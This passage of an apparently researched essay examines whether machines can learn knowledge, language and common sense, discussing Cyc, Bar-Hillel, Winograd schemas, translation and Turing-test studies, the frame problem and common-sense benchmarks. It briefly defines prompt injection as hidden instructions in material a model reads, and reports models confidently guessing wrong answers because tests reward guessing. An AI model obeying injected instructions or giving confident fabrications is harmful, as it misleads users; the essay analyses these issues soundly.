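| of | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| France | 10.8 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
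| is | 10.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Paris | 10.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **54.1** | | **11.4** |

The loss on "France" stays fairly high because nothing earlier in the sentence determines which country comes next. Grammar alone makes "of" easy to predict. But a model that had learned only grammar, and predicted some place name after "is", might give "Paris" a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9. To lower that loss to 0.1, the model has to store the fact.

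According to *Process vs. Product*, developers chose next-word prediction because it gives them trillions of examples with known answers. The network starts out with each token as an arbitrary number, which is the condition Yudkowsky's test was meant to create. Whatever the network learns about "Paris" comes from how its number appears among the others.

A single training update changes a model very little, so a fact usually has to appear many times, in different wordings, before the model learns it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

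Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022) showed that a model can store more than memorized sentences. They altered a small part of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to questions worded quite differently. But unlike a logical statement in Cyc, a fact in a network can be easier to recall in one direction than the other. When Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on a large set of celebrities and their parents, it could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time.

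This looks a lot like the master trick Yudkowsky had in mind, although it works only with the enormous amount of content that Hanson thought essential. It also removes one of Hanson's reasons for doubting a sudden takeoff, because a training run can absorb more facts in months than Cyc's staff entered in 40 years, and anyone who copies the weights also gets the knowledge. His other reasons hold up better. Most of the text was available to every developer, and techniques spread quickly between companies, so a fast way to gather knowledge didn't give any one company a monopoly on it.

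### Recall and hallucination

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested how much knowledge this kind of training stores. They gave language models sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked each model's top choice. Google's BERT correctly filled in about 32 percent of a large set of facts drawn from Wikipedia. A program designed to extract facts from text, which had help recognizing names, got about 34 percent.

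A year later, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, without letting it look anything up. After seeing a few sample questions, it answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, slightly more than a system that had trained on the quiz and could search Wikipedia.

Developers then needed harder questions. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for the company's own models, and GPT-4o answered 38 percent of them correctly. In November 2025, Google reported a score of 72 percent for Gemini 3 Pro on a cleaned-up version. These scores measure only recall, and in ordinary use a model can often also search the web.

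Models still make things up, which researchers call hallucination. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis asked a range of models 6,000 difficult questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers, at about 53 percent. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one 88 percent of the time instead of declining. In February 2026 the company reported that this rate had fallen to about 50 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

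Adam Kalai and colleagues explained part of the problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and appear in the training data once or not at all, so the model can only guess. Most tests then reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns no points and a wrong answer scores no lower. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

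Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose a point on average if it answered (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline to answer.

Developers can already change this behavior to some extent. OpenAI reported that its older o4-mini model got 24 percent of SimpleQA questions right and 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22 percent right but only 26 percent wrong, because it declined to answer about half the questions.

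A language model that answers most of a hard quiz from memory has acquired a great deal of knowledge that nobody entered as a rule, which refutes the claim that people have to write a machine's knowledge in by hand. Hallucination does little to support that claim, though it makes language models unreliable in a way that Cyc is not, because every conclusion Cyc reaches can be traced to a written statement.

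### Paying for what nobody wrote down

AI companies still pay for human expertise. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that their spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year. Some of that money buys worked examples from specialists, and some buys training environments, which are simulated workplaces or games where a model can attempt a task many times and receive a score. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments, said a shortage of experts holds the work back. One of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The project needs people skilled at breaking into AI systems, who are in limited supply.

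This is recognizably Feigenbaum's bottleneck, but the specialist has a different job. A knowledge engineer needed the specialist to explain the rule behind a decision, whereas a model can learn from the decision itself, or from a judgment about which of two answers is better. A doctor who can't explain how she spots a bad diagnosis can still mark one as bad. Training by example avoids much of Polanyi's difficulty, as long as somebody demonstrates or grades the skill.

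Deep learning needs far more examples than a person does. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on about a trillion words, 10,000 times as many, and Meta's Llama 3 (2024) used more than ten times as much text as Chinchilla. Language models can pick up a new fact from a single mention in a conversation, but by default they don't retain it after the conversation ends.

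Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues that a much more efficient way of learning must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He told Transformer that he expects automated AI research to find one quickly. In mathematics and coding, models can already produce much of their own training material, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. A program can generate many problems and keep only those whose solutions pass the check.

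Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the shortage of data would lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. AI research depends on skills such as choosing a promising experiment or running a huge computing cluster, and much of that knowledge exists only in the heads of the people who do the work, so even better learning methods would have no records to learn it from. Reed expects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to train on them would fail.

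## Is understanding language possible only for a full human-level intelligence?

Lenat had his staff type facts into Cyc because he thought a program needs everyday knowledge before it can understand what it reads. Many AI researchers went further and concluded that understanding language would take the whole of human intelligence. They called a problem like this AI-complete. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, which are so closely related that a fast method for solving any one of them would provide a fast method for all the others. In the same way, anyone who solved an AI-complete problem would have solved human-level AI. The argument that language is such a problem goes roughly like this:

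1. Ordinary sentences are ambiguous, and readers settle on the right meaning by using what they know about the world.
2. People write about everything, so no limited stock of knowledge or reasoning is enough.
3. A machine that understands text as well as people do therefore needs everything that human intelligence includes.

If understanding language is AI-complete, it can't be a step toward human-level AI, because any machine that understood language would already have human-level intelligence. But the analogy with NP-completeness is loose. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to translate other problems into it. Nobody has shown how to translate every task that requires intelligence into one of understanding language, so calling language AI-complete was an informed guess about how hard it is.

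### The box in the pen

The best-known example comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation since the early 1950s and had lost faith in its main goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a short story in which a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

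In a story by Bar-Hillel, a boy finds his toy box in a pen. Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Neither the story nor the dictionaries that translation programs used gave the sizes of these objects.

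Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that a computer could identify the meaning of a word from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. A program might learn to translate "pen" into French as "plume" whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It would then translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen," where "pen" means an enclosure.

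Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical." Even an encyclopedia wouldn't be enough, he argued, because people in a sense know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do so.

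Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and he thought they might be rare in some scientific texts. But he argued that as long as they occur occasionally, a machine can't match a qualified translator unless a human editor corrects its output. He also warned against assuming that a program that does 80 percent of the work is nearly finished. He expected the rest to take many times as much effort and a few percent to remain out of reach forever.

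Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that a machine couldn't have it. A language model acquires something like his universal encyclopedia as a by-product of learning to predict text. This knowledge also makes Weaver's idea workable. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, it calculates how relevant the surrounding tokens are to the current one and mixes in their numbers accordingly, so "pen" ends up with a different list in a story about a toy box than in a sentence about ink. Training on a huge amount of other text sets the weights that control the mixing, so information about the sizes of boxes and playpens can affect the result. Bar-Hillel's sentence is no longer a fair test, because people have discussed it so often that a model could have picked up the answer.

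### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011, Hector Levesque, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made up of sentences that seem to require the same kind of knowledge. Here is his first example:

The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" obviously refers to the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after a similar pair in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding.

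The pairing was meant to block statistical shortcuts. A program that always assumes a pronoun refers to the most recently mentioned thing will choose the suitcase in both versions and get exactly one right. Any other clue that doesn't depend on the word that changes will also lead to one right answer per pair. The test uses one randomly chosen version of each pair, so a program that relies on such clues should score about 50 percent.

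Levesque needed separate rules to exclude clues that depend on the changing word. He excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. He also excluded a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Both versions had to read so naturally that people wouldn't notice the ambiguity.

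These rules made schemas surprisingly hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, could write about three an hour. The standard collection has only 273 sentences, and a later analysis found that simple word associations could solve 37 of them.

The only formal contest, held in 2016, had a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems, taken mostly from published writing. The best of the six systems got 58 percent right. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge and did no better than chance, because their builders had given them only the facts needed for the published examples. Another system of this kind solved 84 percent of the schemas when people analyzed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software did both.

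Language models made rapid progress soon afterwards. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le found a simple way to use them in 2018: replace "it" with each candidate in turn and see which sentence the model considers more probable. If "is too large" is a likelier continuation of "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy" than of the same words ending in "the suitcase", the program chooses the trophy. These are some of the scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected for the 273 sentences:

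| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model built for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on about 40,000 similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

In most studies, people scored between 90 and 96 percent on tests of this kind. GPT-3's result is more impressive than RoBERTa's because nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to resolve pronouns. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format, and reported that this made little difference to the score.

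### Repairing the test

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to fix the challenge's weaknesses in *WinoGrande* (2019). They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then filtered out ones that contained statistical giveaways. They used RoBERTa to convert each sentence into numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of these. If more than three quarters of the classifiers could solve a sentence, it became a candidate for removal. About 12,000 sentences remained after filtering.

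According to *WinoWhat* (2025), people got 94 percent of the new set right, and the best model at the time got 79 percent. By 2021, a model trained further on the set reached about 91 percent. GPT-4 got 87.5 percent in 2023 after seeing only a few examples.

The filtering had also damaged the test. It often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so more than half of the remaining sentences had no twin to offset any gain from a shortcut. Some sentences were also badly written. In one, the task was to decide whether the tablecloths or the tables "were square", but the sentence had already described the tablecloths as square and the tables as round.

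Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, co-wrote the 2022 account of its defeat. They concluded that solving Winograd schemas is not evidence of general common sense, let alone intelligence. Several researchers had warned them. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

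Kocijan and colleagues also noted that the systems of the time often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for an answer they had got right. Those systems came before models trained to write out their reasoning, so this is weak evidence about current models. Their more lasting criticism is of their own assumption, when designing the test, that a machine must use knowledge of the world to resolve pronouns because people do. The case for AI-completeness relies on the same unsupported inference from how people read to what a machine needs.

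### Translation since 2025

Translation is a broader test than pronouns, because translators have to deal with whatever the author wrote. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems on whole documents, including news articles, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech. They used recent texts so that systems were unlikely to have seen them in training. For news, speech and social media, they also used software to select the passages that looked hardest to translate.

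Professional annotators then checked the results. Human translations were in the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, so in the other 9 at least one machine ranked higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, was the best system overall and beat the other machines in 14 pairs. Fiction was the easiest material to translate and speech the hardest, probably because the speech recognition software had made transcription mistakes. Even the best systems had trouble with unusual input, complicated sentences, specialist vocabulary and grammatical gender in some languages.

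This doesn't mean that machines translate better than the best human translators. Annotators compare particular translations, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that they often disagree about quality. WMT (2025), announcing a separate contest on terminology, described general translation between major languages as nearly human in quality, but translation in law, finance and science as far from solved. Bar-Hillel expected some scientific texts to contain few of his troublesome sentences, but the difficulty in translating such texts now is to use the correct technical term every time.

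Designers of translation tests have had to keep looking for harder material. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper by the AI company Cohere about its own translation model, says the best systems have mostly solved a popular test from 2024 and that the 2026 WMT test is much harder. Systems still make many mistakes. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators for the 2026 contest marked about 561,000 errors in the output of 48 systems, including weak ones, and rated just under half as major.

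Bar-Hillel recommended combining machine translation with a human editor, and this may still be the best arrangement. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that gave machine translations edited by people an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations that people wrote from scratch an average of 13.3. But automatic rankings can be badly wrong. In 2025, a system that came first in nearly all of them did considerably worse when people rated it. The FACET model may have ranked the edited translations first only because they stayed close to the wording of the original.

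Bar-Hillel claimed that fully automatic translation could not approach the quality of a qualified translator, at least for the foreseeable future. That is now false for general texts in widely spoken languages. But it held for more than half a century, so his forecast was much better than his argument that no imaginable program could translate that well.

### Passing for human

Conversation is an even broader test. In the game Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-way game with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants.

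The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each. Two of the language models played some games with minimal instructions and others with a detailed persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and usually replies in fewer than five words. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A score of 50 percent means interrogators chose the machine as often as the human.

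| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, they picked it over the real human nearly three times out of four. Turing had predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, about 25 years after the date he predicted.

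But the game measures how human a machine seems, not how intelligent it is. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA, though it is far more capable. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. One of the best reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something, so the persona helped GPT-4.5 partly by hiding its abilities.

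*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges made the right final choice in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, and were undecided in 3. The model therefore passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. However, the rates of right and wrong answers differed by 3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 33, so the judges could have had a real advantage that the study was too small to detect.

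### What fluent machines imply

Machines can now translate nearly as well as professionals and pass for people in short conversations, which challenges the view that understanding language requires full human-level intelligence.

Perhaps understanding language never required full human-level intelligence. Playing chess well also once seemed to require general intelligence, until Deep Blue beat the world champion without it. If the same is true of language, the objection fails, because machines can master language well before they reach human level and then use it to learn other things. But then their fluency doesn't prove that human-level AI is close.

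Or perhaps language does draw on the whole of intelligence, and fluent models are closer to human level than skeptics admit. If so, the objection becomes an argument for Chalmers's equivalence premise. This view has some support, since the same models can also write software and prove theorems. But strict AI-completeness implies that a machine can't become fluent before it has the rest of human intelligence, and GPT-3 wrote fluent English in 2020 while getting only about 29 percent of two-digit multiplication problems right.

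I think the objection wrongly treated understanding as all or nothing. Understanding every text as well as people do may well require a complete human intelligence, but a machine can learn something from reading without understanding that much. A model that understands a little can use it to predict slightly harder text, and training improves its understanding and its predictions together. Lenat's problem, that a machine needs knowledge before it can gain more by reading, disappears in the same way.

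Skeptics can avoid both conclusions by denying that the models understand anything. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, made the classic argument for this in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match symbols by their shapes and pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. The man doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

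A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and room. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not know what the symbols meant. Critics respond that a real program would involve far more steps than anyone could carry out or imagine, so our intuitions about the man aren't reliable.

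The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on whether machines understand language, because Chalmers defined intelligence by behavior. He pointed out that machines producing apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they had minds. Searle also assumed that the Chinese room answers perfectly. If it could answer a request to design a better room, the cycle of self-improvement could begin without anyone in the room understanding Chinese.

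Chalmers's definition doesn't answer other critics, who predict that a machine without understanding will behave differently. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

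Bender and Koller tried a similar question on GPT-2 and got useless answers. Later models give sensible answers, which counts against the prediction that such systems would fail as soon as a conversation required more than small talk. But Bender and Koller's central claim is only that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. Current models also learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code, so their success doesn't refute that claim. Their training text also contains far more about bears than two islanders would ever write to each other.

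In March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in the New York Times that language models are poor theories of human language, because children learn grammar from very little data and the mind looks for explanations rather than correlations. They also claimed that models can learn human languages and languages impossible for humans with equal ease. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 by training small models on artificial versions of English, some with scrambled word order and others with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned these versions less efficiently than ordinary English. Chomsky's point about children is much harder to dispute, since models still need far more words than a child hears.

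## Does common sense resist machines?

Common sense is the knowledge of objects, people and situations that people use without effort. Writers rarely state it because they expect every reader to have it. A recipe tells you to crack two eggs into a bowl, for example, but doesn't add that the bowl should be the right way up. The staff of the Cyc project tried to type this knowledge into a computer. Some critics doubted that a machine could use it even if it had all of it, because the machine would have to find the few facts that matter at a given moment among millions.

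### The frame problem

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", made the first serious proposal for a machine with common sense in 1959. *Programs with Common Sense* described an "advice taker" that would store facts as sentences in logic and draw conclusions from them. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it can work out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. His example was a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Given that the car is also at home, that people can walk around a home and that they can drive around a county, the program would conclude that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

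Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation, said in the discussion of McCarthy's paper that it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which I. J. Good had recently proposed. His serious complaint was that McCarthy had put off the decisive question of how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the ones it needed.

McCarthy's approach soon ran into a related difficulty, the frame problem: how to tell a machine what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

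- After you paint an object a certain color, it has that color.
- After you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose a red object is in the house, and you paint it blue and then move it to the garden. Anyone can see that there is now a blue object in the garden. But if a program has only the rules that painting an object changes its color and moving it changes its location, it can prove only that the object is in the garden. No rule excludes the possibility that moving the object also changed its color.

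The programmer can add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't affect its color and painting it doesn't affect its position. But most actions don't affect most properties, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

It would be much shorter to say that everything stays the same unless there is evidence otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express this rule, because it never lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion. But if you learn that someone moved the object into a pot of paint, you should give up your conclusion about its color. McCarthy and others developed logics that allow for such exceptions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this technical version of the problem is more or less solved.

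### Dreyfus on relevance

Philosophers saw a harder problem behind the technical one. A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon that was in it, but the teapot and the temperature of the room have not changed. A robot with human-level knowledge can't check every belief each time it moves its arm, so it should check only the relevant ones. But relevance depends on what the robot is doing. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup is ready to fill, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare.

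A programmer could write rules for which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then have to recognize the context. Dreyfus argued that it could do so only by picking out relevant features, and that their relevance would depend on a broader context, which the robot would also have to recognize. The programmer therefore faces "a regress of contexts". Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing give them a feel for a situation before they analyze it.

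Papert (1968) answered this style of argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, saying that Dreyfus's failure to imagine an algorithm doesn't show that none exists. That was fair, but for decades nobody produced one, and Cyc's history suggests that Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules.

His conclusion about machines needs a further premise, which is that a machine can find relevant facts only by following such rules. Language models don't work that way. A transformer weighs the relevance of the surrounding tokens by computing a score sⱼ for each token j in the text so far and converting the scores into weights:

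wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Nobody writes a rule for these scores, and they change when the robot in the text is cleaning the cupboard instead of making tea.

A standard neural network doesn't have to search for the knowledge stored in its own weights, because it uses every weight for every token. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, this takes about 140 billion operations per token, which a modern AI chip can do in a small fraction of a second. The network can therefore use all its stored knowledge at every step, which would be impractical for a robot with a database.

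This doesn't guarantee that the network gives the right facts enough influence, and some philosophers think a version of the frame problem affects neural networks too. But people have no such guarantee either. A novice chess player often misses the consequences of a move despite knowing all the rules.

Hubert Dreyfus took neural networks seriously well before they worked. In 1988, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the logical and neural schools of AI and argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Language models have none of these, yet they usually interpret everyday situations sensibly, having learned from text written by people who have bodies and needs. The brothers may have been right that our sense of relevance comes from our bodies, needs and emotions, but wrong that every learner must acquire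 it firsthand.

### The first-step fallacy

In 2012, Dreyfus turned his argument against people who were forecasting a singularity. He borrowed an idea from Bar-Hillel, the "first-step fallacy", which is to treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal. Climbing a hill, Dreyfus wrote, is no assurance that you will reach the sky if you keep going. The argument goes roughly like this:

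1. AI programs have had some limited successes.
2. These count as progress toward human-level AI only if a continuous path leads from one to the other.
3. Common sense is an obstacle that breaks the path.
4. The successes are therefore no reason to expect human-level AI, let alone superintelligence.

The first premise is true, but the second is too strong, because a success can be evidence, though not proof, that the approach will keep working. When skeptics have said in advance that an obstacle is impassable, getting past it should raise anyone's estimate of how far the approach can go.

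Dreyfus could defend the third premise in 2012. He said there was no reason to think that researchers were making progress toward AI, or that AI was even possible. That position became hard to maintain once machines began to answer the kind of question he had said they couldn't. Common sense is no longer a good example of an obstacle to AI, but there may be others that nobody has identified, so his warning still applies to anyone who infers superintelligence directly from the latest test results.

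### An object on a table

LeCun thought the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, and he attributed this to their training data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*, January 2022), he said that babies acquire their background knowledge in the first few months of life, mostly by watching. This is why a learner driver knows not to drive off a cliff without having tried it, whereas a reinforcement learning system with no model of the world would have to do it thousands of times to learn that it's a bad idea.

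LeCun gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed no text in the world explains this, and concluded that even a vastly more powerful language model, which he called "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

GPT-4, which came out 14 months later, handles such questions easily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited LeCun's prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an example of skeptics being proved wrong.

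Contrary to what critics assumed, a model can learn things that a text doesn't explain. People write about coffee that spills when someone bumps the table, and about magicians who pull away a tablecloth and leave the plates standing. A model predicts such passages better if it has learned how objects on tables behave, so training favors that knowledge even if nobody states it.

But one example is a weak test of what text can teach. By the time developers trained later models, the interview and many discussions of it were on the internet. GPT-4 could also accept images, so it wasn't a pure test of learning from text. The short answer also leaves out part of what people know. Friction can accelerate an object by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the object and the table and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.3, the object moves with the table if the table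 accelerates at less than about 2.9 meters per second squared, and slides if the table accelerates faster. A marble will roll in either case. A better test would ask about many such variations in wording that nobody has used before.

LeCun has since put more weight on the quantity of data. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he compares the text used to train a large model, which would take a person half a million years to read, with what a four-year-old has seen in 16,000 waking hours. He has estimated elsewhere that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, which comes to about 115 trillion bytes over those hours. Training a model on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each uses about 90 trillion bytes.

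The data totals for vision and text are similar, but they don't measure knowledge. Each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before, while text is a summary of what people found worth recording. Children born blind also acquire common sense. LeCun says they get the data through touch, though touch probably supplies much less than vision does.

### When did Egypt cross the Golden Gate Bridge?

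In June 2022, Hofstadter, who had warned Davis about the Winograd schemas, published in The Economist some questions that he and David Bender had written for GPT-3. When asked when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-3 answered October 2017. It also answered that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the world record for walking across the English Channel is 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

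A common reply was that GPT-3 could recognize nonsense questions but answered them anyway, because in most documents an answer follows a question. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* prompted GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected a question about how a poppycock reveals its inner confabulation, but in one run it also rejected a sensible question about who President Harding's great-grandparents were. A second contributor got better answers with different settings, although GPT-3 then rejected the question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it could have answered with "no".

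One contributor argued that the instruction makes the test much easier. Suppose GPT-3 normally gives a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. For that chance to reach 80 percent, the odds must rise from 1:9,999 to 4:1, so the wording must be about 40,000 times as likely in a nonsense question as in a real one. Only a good grasp of countries and bridges provides evidence that strong. If the instruction raises the initial chance to one in three, the odds start at 1:2 and the wording need only be 8 times as likely. An odd combination of words such as "transport" and "Egypt" might be enough.

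Tests by Davis support Hofstadter's view of GPT-3. Davis allowed it to answer "yo be real" or "I don't know". It correctly rejected a question about the name of the Prophet Amos's pet lobster, but it failed to answer correctly when asked whether someone can put a tomato on their driver's license, or whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, someone reported in the same discussion that it handled Hofstadter's questions correctly without special instructions. Hofstadter was describing GPT-3 and didn't say what later models would do, so this can't refute him, but it does count against readers who took the hollowness to be permanent. One of his questions was less absurd than it looked, since a man had walked from France to England through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.

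Researchers still test models with nonsense questions. Those in Peter Gostev's BullshitBench (2026) are harder to spot because they combine real professional terms in meaningless ways. Some models challenge most of these questions, while others often answer them confidently.

### Scores against people

Collections of test questions measure common sense better than single examples do. Each question in *HellaSwag* (Rowan Zellers and colleagues, 2019) describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four possible endings. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that other models couldn't tell from real ones. People found most of the wrong endings silly.

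The questions in *PIQA* (Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, 2020) are about handling physical objects. One is about how to separate an egg yolk from the white using a plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it, so that suction lifts the yolk. The wrong answer is to keep pushing instead of releasing it.

SimpleBench, launched in 2024 by the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained, uses questions that contain a distraction. In one, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five per minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. The test-taker must work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan. The distraction is the easy arithmetic, in which four minutes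 at five per minute makes 20 cubes, so Beth added 11 in the third.

| Test | Guessing | People | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% (BERT, 2019) | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| PIQA | 50% | 95% | 77% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 82.8% (GPT-3, 2020) |
| SimpleBench | 17% | 83.7% | 41.7% (o1-preview, 2024) | 79.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |

GPT-3's score on PIQA is better evidence against LeCun's claim than the table example, because GPT-3 learned only from text and the test has thousands of questions. OpenAI found that up to 29 percent of the questions might have appeared in the training data, but the score was only about 3 points lower without those questions.

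HellaSwag is less reliable than its scores suggest. Pavel Chizhov and colleagues (2025) showed models the four endings without the preceding scene, and more than 65 percent of the models' choices stayed the same. Models can evidently do well partly by picking the better-written ending. The human score on SimpleBench comes from only nine people, so the remaining 4-point gap means little.

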